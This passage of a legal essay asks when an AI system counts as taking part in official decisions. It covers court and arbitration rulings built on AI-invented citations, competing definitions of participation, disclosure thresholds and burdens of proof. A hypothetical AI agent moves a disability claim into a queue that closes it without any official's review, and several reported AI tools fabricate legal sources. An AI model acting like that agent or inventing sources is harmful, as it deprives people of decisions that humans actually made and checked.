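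The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes both sides. LaPaglia's lawyers pointed to statements in the award that were not in the evidence, including one about horror elements on the children's game platform Roblox. They had also submitted the Roblox paragraph to ChatGPT, which classified it as probably AI-generated. Valve replied that this was an opinion about one paragraph, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel for citing cases that AI had made up.

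The judge dismissed the petition in December 2025 without considering the AI question. The federal arbitration statute does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear such a case, and the sum in dispute was too small to give the court that power on another basis (LexisNexis, *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award*, 2026).

ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is poor evidence. The Roblox statement is much better evidence, because it raises a problem whether a person or an AI wrote it. A decision-maker who relies on a fact outside the record has not decided on the evidence, and LaPaglia could have argued this without proving that the arbitrator used AI.

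Mr Elsbury noticed that letters rejecting claims for research tax credits were oddly uniform, and in December 2023 he asked HMRC, the British tax authority, whether AI was involved. HMRC refused to confirm or deny this, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) reports that a tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether, and if so when, it had used AI in rejecting the claims. The order concerned HMRC's general practice, so the answer would not show what AI had contributed to any one refusal.

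### Invented cases and invented witnesses

Defects can also be visible in the decision itself. An arbitrator dismissed a clinic's claim for millions of dollars against a public health authority, but the court decisions and other legal sources he relied on did not exist. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* (April 2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this was apparently the first time a state court had set aside an award drafted with AI.

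Under the ruling, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) summarises it, an arbitrator can use AI for research, structuring arguments and drafting, but cannot delegate the legal analysis to it or adopt its output without careful review. Minor use would not invalidate an award. Here the invented sources were the core of the reasoning, so the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the maxim "he who decides must hear", the same principle as in *Morgan*. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator.

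South African judges reached a different result on similar facts. An acting judge in Johannesburg had ruled on where two separated parents should send their children to school. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that his judgment contained at least 11 false or inaccurate citations, including one to a case that did not exist. The father asked for a new hearing, but the appeal judges found the result correct and upheld it. In a separate judgment, Judge Ingrid Opperman made no finding about AI because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She wrote that she would have held that the father's rights had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision-maker was a machine". She referred the acting judge to the body that disciplines lawyers, since the one that disciplines permanent judges had no authority over him.

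The difference between the two cases is defensible. The clinic had not received a real decision from the arbitrator it chose, and the court that annulled the award left the dispute to a new arbitrator. The South African appeal judges, by contrast, could examine the dispute themselves and give proper reasons for the order. Their review protected the father from a wrong result, but it did not show that the first judge had decided the case himself.

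Two federal judges in the United States withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025 over fabricated material (The Washington Times, 2025). One, Julien Neals of New Jersey, later said that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. The other, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, quoted phrases that the law did not contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026).

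When the state pointed this out, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, removed the original from public view and called the errors "clerical". The corrected version still cited a case that did not exist. He later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and the draft had skipped his office's usual review. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled the longer-lasting injunction he had since issued and gave the case to another judge, also citing misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

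The appeals court could compare the two versions only because the state's lawyers had attached the original to a later motion. A benefits department that overwrites a faulty summary with a corrected one would destroy the best evidence of what its officer read.

After a Quebec judgment cited fake cases, the province's courts adopted guidelines on generative AI, which Lee (2026) describes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. Judges can use it to revise or translate text they have written and to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. These rules might not allow McNall's summaries, since summarising involves judging which facts matter. The American Arbitration Association permits more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, but its arbitrators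 must exercise independent judgment, check outputs against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used.

### Did the official know enough?

Officials often have to find evidence themselves, whereas judges and arbitrators usually get it from the parties. British law requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before deciding. The rule comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils, and abandon an approved plan to replace them. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. He thought the council was unreasonable to try to select pupils in the time left, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate.

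The Lords ruled against the Education Secretary. Lord Diplock asked whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Education Secretary knew that teachers had threatened not to help select pupils, but he had not found out whether the council could do it without them. A department that knows its AI summaries sometimes omit evidence, but has not found out how often, is in a similar position.

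Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the *Tameside* duty should require the authority to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out about it. Huq is concerned with what the legal scholar Oliver Butler calls "augmented" decision-making, in which AI assists an official instead of replacing them. Article 22C gives no protection in such cases.

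The obstacle is the standard that judges apply. In the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, the High Court said that authorities decide for themselves what inquiries to make. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not whenever another inquiry would have been sensible. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that it is sufficient for decisions to which AI contributes significantly, and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk.

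Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because what a rational authority needs to know depends on the circumstances and, if it relies heavily on a system, can include whether the system works. This argument is persuasive when a department has done no testing at all, or has found serious errors and ignored them. It is less persuasive when the testing was poor. Suppose a department checks 200 summaries, finds two with false statements and goes ahead without checking for omissions. A court might well say that checking for omissions would have been sensible but that the department did not act irrationally by failing to do so. Under Craig's more searching review, the department would have to justify that failure.

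Even excellent testing would not have found the missing letter. If 98% of summaries are complete, the department may reasonably trust the system, but this claimant's summary is among the other 2%. Her stronger argument is that the officer had to decide how disabled she was without reading her doctor's letter, which was in the department's file. She would still have to show that the letter was so central that deciding without it was irrational, which would be harder if the file contained a good deal of evidence against her.

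### Could the official justify it from the record?

The older rules and the AI cases share a test, though no court has stated it in these words. A decision is the official's own if they could reach and justify the result from the primary record, which for a judge or arbitrator includes the actual law. The table applies this test to the main cases.

| Case | Could the decider justify the result from the record? | What happened to the decision? |
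|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* | Not if he had read none of the evidence | The Court later declared it void |
| *Anderson* | Yes, the judge had outlined the findings first | It stood |
| *Medpro* | The written reasons did not show it | The Upper Tribunal found the reasons inadequate |
| *Evans* | Yes, the judge had checked the summaries | The order included a statement about AI |
| *ARIHQ* | No, the legal sources did not exist | The court annulled it |
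| South African school case | Unclear, but the appeal judges could | It stood, and the judge faces an investigation |

*Morgan* and *Medpro* require that the decider could have justified the decision at the time, from material they had actually considered. An officer who read only the summary fails this test, even if a tribunal later finds good grounds for refusal elsewhere in the file. The South African case shows why it isn't enough that somebody could justify the result afterwards. If it were, an automatic refusal would become the officer's own decision whenever the file supported it.

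The test is practical because it does not require proof that AI changed the result, or even that anyone used AI. A tribunal can ask the department which documents the officer opened and where in them each reason comes from. Departments could prepare by having officers cite a page of the file for every finding in a refusal letter. Because software can also add page references, the officer would still need to have opened those pages.

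The test will miss some of AI's influence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an officer could justify either result from the file, so the test cannot show that a draft refusal tipped the balance, as the experiments with writing assistants suggest it might. A decision can also pass the test even though AI took part in it. McNall's decision was his own, but he still thought it right to tell the parties what the software had done.

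## Which definitions still work when the AI gives no verdict?

Asking whether officials could justify a result from the record tests the officials, and a decision can pass that test even though software helped to make it. A definition of participation has to test the software's contribution. Six definitions have serious support. Each says that an AI system took part in a decision under a different condition:

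- Formal authority: no person with the power to decide approved the result.
- Little human judgement: nobody really considered the case, even if somebody approved the result.
- Output list: the system produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about the person.
- Effect on the outcome: this person's result would have been different without the system.
- Presumed influence: the system's output became the decision or reached the decider beforehand, unless the deployer proves that it had no influence.
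- Control over facts, options and reasons: the system decided alone, or it determined which of these reached the decider by adding, removing or selecting them.

Presumed influence is broader here than in Colorado's rules, which exempt many tools that summarise or draft.

The definitions disagree mainly about where in a process to look for the decision. A 2019 slide in Binns (2019), *Explaining algorithms and automation*, asks "Where is the decision? Who / what made it?" Two years later Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, listed five difficulties in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to processes with several stages:

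- Human input can be adequate overall while software alone settles some people's cases.
- It is unclear which stage contains the decision.
- It is unclear whether a serious effect must occur or only be possible.
- Early automation can rule out results that a person might have reached later.
- Attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones.

They doubt that courts can find clear and consistent answers for many realistic processes. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thinks the focus on the final step may be the most serious of the five.

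The table applies the six definitions to the disability refusal. "Depends" means the answer depends on what the officer did or would have done. An asterisk marks a disputable answer.

| What the system did | Formal authority | Little human judgement | Output list | Effect on the outcome | Presumed influence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the claim automatically | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
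| Recommended refusal | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes* |
| Gave a high risk score | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes* |
| Left the letter out of the summary | No | No* | No | Depends | Yes* | Yes |
| Drafted the refusal first | No | Depends | Yes* | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Selected the claim for examination | No | No | Yes* | Usually | Yes* | Yes* |
| Corrected the spelling | No | No | No | No | No | No |

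### Definitions that look at the decider

Under the formal authority definition, even the software's part in the automatic refusal can be disputed, because in law the department refused the claim, although no official saw it. On that reading, software never takes part in any decision. A broader reading counts the software as taking part in this refusal, but no longer does so once the department pays someone to click "approve".

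Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why a compulsory click can look more important than it is. They distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom no decision can be made, from one who acts as a switch and can stop or change a process that otherwise runs alone. An officer whose approval the system requires is a gate, even if the approval is routine. But formal authority shows only a person's position, and two people in the same position can form their judgements differently, one independently of the machine and the other through it.

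The "little human judgement" definition covers the routine click. Like the European and British rules, it probably doesn't cover the summary, although the claimant could dispute that if the officer never opened the file. The definition helps establish whether a person decided, but it is little help in identifying software that shaped what the person considered.

### When a recommendation becomes a summary

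The output list can fail when the department rewords the output. A list that includes opinions would still cover the recommendation renamed as a "case summary", because that text ended with a view of the medical evidence. But suppose the department then asks for facts only, and the model writes: "At her last assessment the claimant walked 200 metres. The assessor recorded no change." Both sentences are true and neither is an opinion, so the list doesn't cover them. The page still omits the doctor's letter, though, and could be just as likely to lead the officer to refuse the claim.

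The draft counts because a finished refusal contains a recommendation to refuse. The selection counts if the model scores or classifies claims, but a deployer can describe the same step as allocating work. The Home Office did this with a tool it used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. It argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). Applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer. The Home Office dropped the tool before a court could hear the case.

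Palmiotto would classify systems by function instead. Her main examples are triage (assigning cases to staff), automated suspicion (marking people for investigation) and the generation of evidence. A Home Office tool that sends complicated residence applications to senior caseworkers performs triage. Another Home Office tool sorts engaged couples into green and red groups to find sham marriages. A red result can lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days, so Palmiotto classes this tool as automated suspicion, although the Home Office called it triage too.

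This improves on the output list because it covers what happens to the person after the label, but it doesn't specify how much influence is enough. A Dutch court faced that problem with SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court found a risk report significantly affected people but had no legal effect. The court left open whether the report was an automated decision.

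### When the officer would have agreed

Defining participation by effect on the outcome has a different weakness. Suppose two officers refuse Anna's and Beth's claims after reading only the system's recommendations. Reading the full files would have led to an award for Beth but still a refusal for Anna. By this definition, the system took part in Beth's decision but not in Anna's. Yet Anna may want to know that nobody read her file either.

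The department also cannot tell which claimant is which until somebody reads both files. Reading them is the review that the finding is supposed to entitle the claimants to, so the definition is circular as a trigger for review. It makes more sense for compensation, because a court will examine the case before it awards any money.

Presumed influence avoids the circle because it depends on what reached the officer and when. It can cover a neutral summary, since an officer can rely on a page that proposes no answer. The department could rebut the presumption by showing that the officer read the medical evidence itself. If the AI selected the claim for examination, the department could show that it would have examined the claim anyway, for instance because it examines every claim above a certain value.

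The department should have to rebut the presumption separately for each output. If an officer recorded a view after reading a summary but before seeing a recommendation, that record does not help rebut the presumption for the summary.

A presumption also needs a rule about which outputs matter. If it covered everything on an officer's screen, it would include the weather forecast.

### Control over facts, options and reasons

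The idea behind the control test has a formal counterpart in computer engineering. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) describes a decision point by the options, the information available at the time, and the criterion for comparing the options. A decider, which can be a person or a program, then picks an option. Whoever sets the options, the information or the criterion helps shape the result without choosing it. In a benefits office, the reasons in a draft match the criterion only loosely, because the law sets the criteria and the draft affects only how an officer applies them.

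An AI system that gives no verdict can still control the facts in a decision by writing a summary, or supply the reasons by writing a draft. It can also control the options. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes tutoring software that lets a pupil ask for a hint or try the step again, but does not show the options of asking a teacher or taking a break. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more generally that AI systems exercise authority before any final decision, for example when they turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score.

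The recommendation and the risk score are disputable because the officer may also have the whole file. They count as taking part in the decision if the officer read them, because the system then added a reason or a prediction that the officer would not otherwise have had. They do not count if the officer never opened them, because nothing reached the decider. The system's selection of this claim counts, even though it chose between claims rather than facts, because no official would otherwise have looked for a ground to refuse the claim. Sending a claim to a senior officer would not count, because that officer sees the same file.

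A study of a hiring tool shows why it matters where an output comes in the process. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) modelled three ways a municipality could use the same AI recruitment system and asked whether recruiters could still tell if a given candidate met the criteria.

| How the municipality uses the tool | Who assesses the candidates? | Can recruiters tell whether a candidate meets the criteria? |
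|---|---|---|
| It checks mandatory requirements only | Staff assess everyone who passes | Yes |
| It also scores and ranks, and staff discuss the ranking | Staff, but without having scored anyone themselves | Partly |
| It ranks, and only the top candidates go forward | Staff assess only the top candidates | Partly for the top candidates, not for the rest |

A definition that lists outputs does not separate the last two arrangements, because both contain a ranking. The control test separates them by how many candidates the ranking removed. When only the top candidates go forward, the hiring manager exercises real judgement about them but cannot consider anyone below the cut-off. The tool can exclude people even in the mildest arrangement. If it misreads an applicant's licence and rejects them for lacking one, no recruiter will assess them. The study analyses the structure of the process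 and does not measure whether different people got the job.

### Ordinary search

The control test is too broad as it stands. If an officer searches a claim file for "doctor" and reads the three passages that come up, the search has determined which facts reached the officer. The same is true of a spam filter that catches the claimant's email, or a web search engine the officer uses to look up a medical condition. If all of these count, nearly every office decision would involve AI, and a notice saying so would be useless.

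Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, discuss a hypothetical borderline program that finds similar past cases for an official deciding a welfare claim. They argue that "decision" in Article 22 should include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone. They acknowledge the obvious objection that this would leave the word "solely" with no purpose.

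A reasonable limit depends on who or what determines what is left out. If a search returns every passage containing the officer's word, the officer made that choice and knows what it was. If a tool picks the ten passages it rates most relevant, the tool determines what is left out, and it counts as taking part in the decision if the officer read those passages instead of the file. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a word search can miss a badly scanned page without the officer knowing. Such a search should not require a notice in every case, but a department that knows its scans are unreadable should still have to answer for that.

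### Requirements and records

A robust definition's result should not change when someone adds a token signature or changes a label. The definition should also exclude spell-checkers and rely on records that an outsider can check. The table compares the six definitions on these points.

| Definition | Same answer after a token signature? | Same answer after a new label? | Excludes spell-checkers? | Records needed |
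|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | No | Yes | Yes | Who approved the result |
| Little human judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | What the officer opened, for how long, and what they changed |
| Output list | Yes | No | Yes | Every output about the claimant |
| Effect on the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | A decision on the same file made without the system |
| Presumed influence | Yes | Yes, if the type of output doesn't matter | Yes, if the officer had already decided | When each output appeared and when the officer recorded a view |
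| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it needs a limit for search | The full file, the output and what the officer opened |

The definition based on effect on the outcome does poorly on records, because it needs a second decision on the same file, which exists only if somebody makes one. The definition based on little human judgement does well on all four requirements but does not cover the summary, so the requirements are necessary but not sufficient. When the model selects claims, the control test also needs data on the claims it did not select.

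The control test can give the wrong result if an outsider has only the output. A tribunal has to compare the summary with the file, which takes time, but it does not have to guess what an officer would have done.

### An agent that takes many small steps

All of this assumes that somebody can identify the relevant output. Identifying it is harder with an AI agent, a program that receives a task in ordinary language and works out its own steps.

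Suppose a department tells an AI agent to get a disability claim ready for an officer. The agent opens the file and asks another agent to compare it with employment records. It emails the doctor's surgery with one question. After two days, it notes that no reply has come and moves the claim to a queue for incomplete applications. An old rule closes incomplete applications after 30 days. The claimant receives a letter saying her claim has closed, although no one has refused it.

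Most of the definitions work poorly when the AI gives no verdict. The formal authority definition leads back to whoever wrote the 30-day rule. The output list doesn't cover the case unless "incomplete" counts as a classification. The presumed influence definition requires an officer who could have been influenced, but nobody read the agent's work before the rule took effect. The definition based on effect on the outcome may fail for each step separately, since the surgery might not have replied within four days either. The definition based on little human judgement works if somebody recognises the closure as a decision. The control test works if we apply it to the whole sequence, because the agent's steps together kept the medical evidence from reaching any official.

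*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) also mainly recommends looking at the whole sequence. Reading a confidential database can be harmless, and so can sending an email outside the organisation, but doing one after the other may be a leak that checking either step alone would not reveal. The paper treats human approval as one more step in the sequence, because an official who approves the last action may not see that an earlier one went wrong.

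A deployer could still hide the agent's part by choosing how to divide up the process. Baum and Laux point out that a person's role depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. A car might need its driver's approval to change lanes but choose the route by itself. A department could similarly describe the agent's work as a dozen small processes, each with an official who could have stepped in. The boundaries should therefore follow the affected person's case, from when she applies, or when the department first takes an interest in her, to the result she receives.

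Keeping adequate records is the hardest part. Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) lists six kinds of information that a decision record needs, including the context, the logic, any human override and the timing. In his analysis, a program with fixed rules can fully supply five of the six, while an AI agent can't fully supply any. An agent's decision is spread over a network of delegated tasks, and the notes that would explain why it acted may vanish when a task ends. He proposes that every agent record the task it received, its reasons, what it delegated and what it produced, under a shared identifier. Even then, agents would supply only four of the six, and only in part. An agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and outside suppliers may not open their models to inspection. Nobody has tested the proposal on a working system.

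*Auditable Agents* (2026) suggests measuring the share of actions that a log can trace back through the whole chain. If a department can trace 38 of 40 actions, the score is 95%. The score is useful for comparing systems, but the two untraced actions could be the email and the move to the queue.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the delegation chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Software cannot pay compensation, so an agent's acceptance of liability means little unless a company would pay on its behalf. Stopping to ask would have helped the claimant, because the agent would have needed an officer's permission before it put her claim on track to be closed.

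### One threshold or several?

Lawmakers could attach every duty to one definition. This would be easier to explain and would give lawyers only one boundary to dispute. With several definitions, a claimant might win an argument about notice and then have to make another about review. Employers operating in both California and Colorado already face this kind of complexity, because the two states' rules take effect on the same day with what Zweifel-Keegan calls "vastly different thresholds".

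The case for several thresholds is that when duties share one threshold, opposition to the costly duties can lead lawmakers to raise it, which also removes the cheap notice requirement, as with Colorado's act.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides responsibility by stage. A prediction must be accurate and fair, a recommendation must rest on proper grounds, a decision must involve real judgement, and whoever carries out the decision must have permission and be able to undo it. This allocates questions clearly, but the first stage is prediction, so a summary that predicts nothing has no obvious place.

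*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) grades risk by the weight of the AI's output relative to other evidence and by the consequences of an error. Those consequences depend partly on whether anyone would detect the error in time. A missing letter is harder to notice than a wrong recommendation, which is a reason to treat upstream contributions more strictly than their apparent influence suggests.

A small number of thresholds, each tied to a definition that suits the duty, seems better than either one threshold or a long scale.

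| Duty | Suitable threshold | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the person that the department used AI | Control over facts, options or reasons | It needs no proof of influence and includes summaries and drafts |
| Explaining the system's part and reviewing the case | Presumed influence that the deployer has not rebutted | The department can avoid the duty by keeping good evidence |
| Paying compensation | Effect on the outcome, normally with fault | A court can examine the whole case first |

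The claimant whose letter went missing would get notice because the system wrote the summary. She would get an explanation and a review unless the department could show that the officer had read her medical evidence. She would get money only if the letter would have changed the result and somebody was at fault. Automatic refusals would meet the first two thresholds without further argument.

### Does a low threshold let people blame the machine?

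A low threshold for disclosure means that many letters will mention AI. Officials might welcome this, because an officer who made a careless decision could point to the notice, and a department could describe a policy choice as a software problem. In the experiments on stories about hacked bank accounts, people rated the user as less of a cause when the software was described in more detail, which gives some support to this worry. A notice that listed five tools might have a similar effect.

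*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that if someone adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever answers for the recommendation answers for the decision. When the recommendation comes from software, responsibility passes to whoever answers for the software. This is sensible when it makes a credit agency answerable that would otherwise owe no explanation, but a benefits department could misuse it as an excuse to send claimants to the supplier.

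But a high threshold also shifts blame. If the summary legally played no part in the decision, the officer who relied on it takes blame that the department and the developer should share. Recording the software's contribution lets people question the department and the developer too.

It is better to keep the threshold low and control what follows from a finding that an AI system took part. Such a finding should never reduce what the department owes the claimant, and the notice should name the person or office that will answer for the decision. A notice could read: "We used software to summarise your file. The department is responsible for this decision, and you can ask us to look at your original documents." Researchers have not tested whether such wording prevents people from blaming the machine, though an experiment would be easy to run.

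### Who should have to prove it?

Normally, whoever makes a claim has to prove it. Under that rule, a claimant would have to show that an AI system influenced the refusal, and the department could stay silent. Deployers have fair reasons to prefer this, because it is hard to prove that an output had no influence, and logging every document an officer opens costs money. Crenshaw complains that the Colorado Department of Law has published no figures on what its rules would cost businesses.

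The deployer may not have the evidence either. The Colorado Department of Law asked in August who should have the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The employer might have to prove something using records that only the agency has.

Human decisions are often badly documented too. Before AI was introduced into the hiring process that Brännström and colleagues studied, recruiters could only partly reconstruct what they had based their scores on, because their notes were informal. A strict burden of proof would hold AI-assisted decisions to a standard that the old process did not meet.

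The opposing argument is that the people affected often know little about the automation. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* explains that they often see only the end of the process, such as a letter about a benefit sanction, and don't know that automation was involved. Even those who do know may need years to get information about the tool, as the Public Law Project, a legal charity, found when it investigated the marriage tool.

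The burden for notice, explanation and review should therefore fall on the deployer, since a wrong presumption does it little harm. An employer that uses an outside agency can require the agency's logs in the contract, but an applicant has no contract with the agency. The poor quality of older records is a reason to improve them, not to leave the claimant guessing.

A claimant seeking compensation should normally still have to prove her case, since a department should not have to pay for every refusal it cannot fully explain, but she needs the evidence to do it. Kerry Thornhill, in a comment to the Colorado regulator published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), asks for specific reasons for each decision and records of what human reviewers considered. If a department had a duty to keep the summary and deleted it, a court should be able to assume that the summary left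 out the letter.
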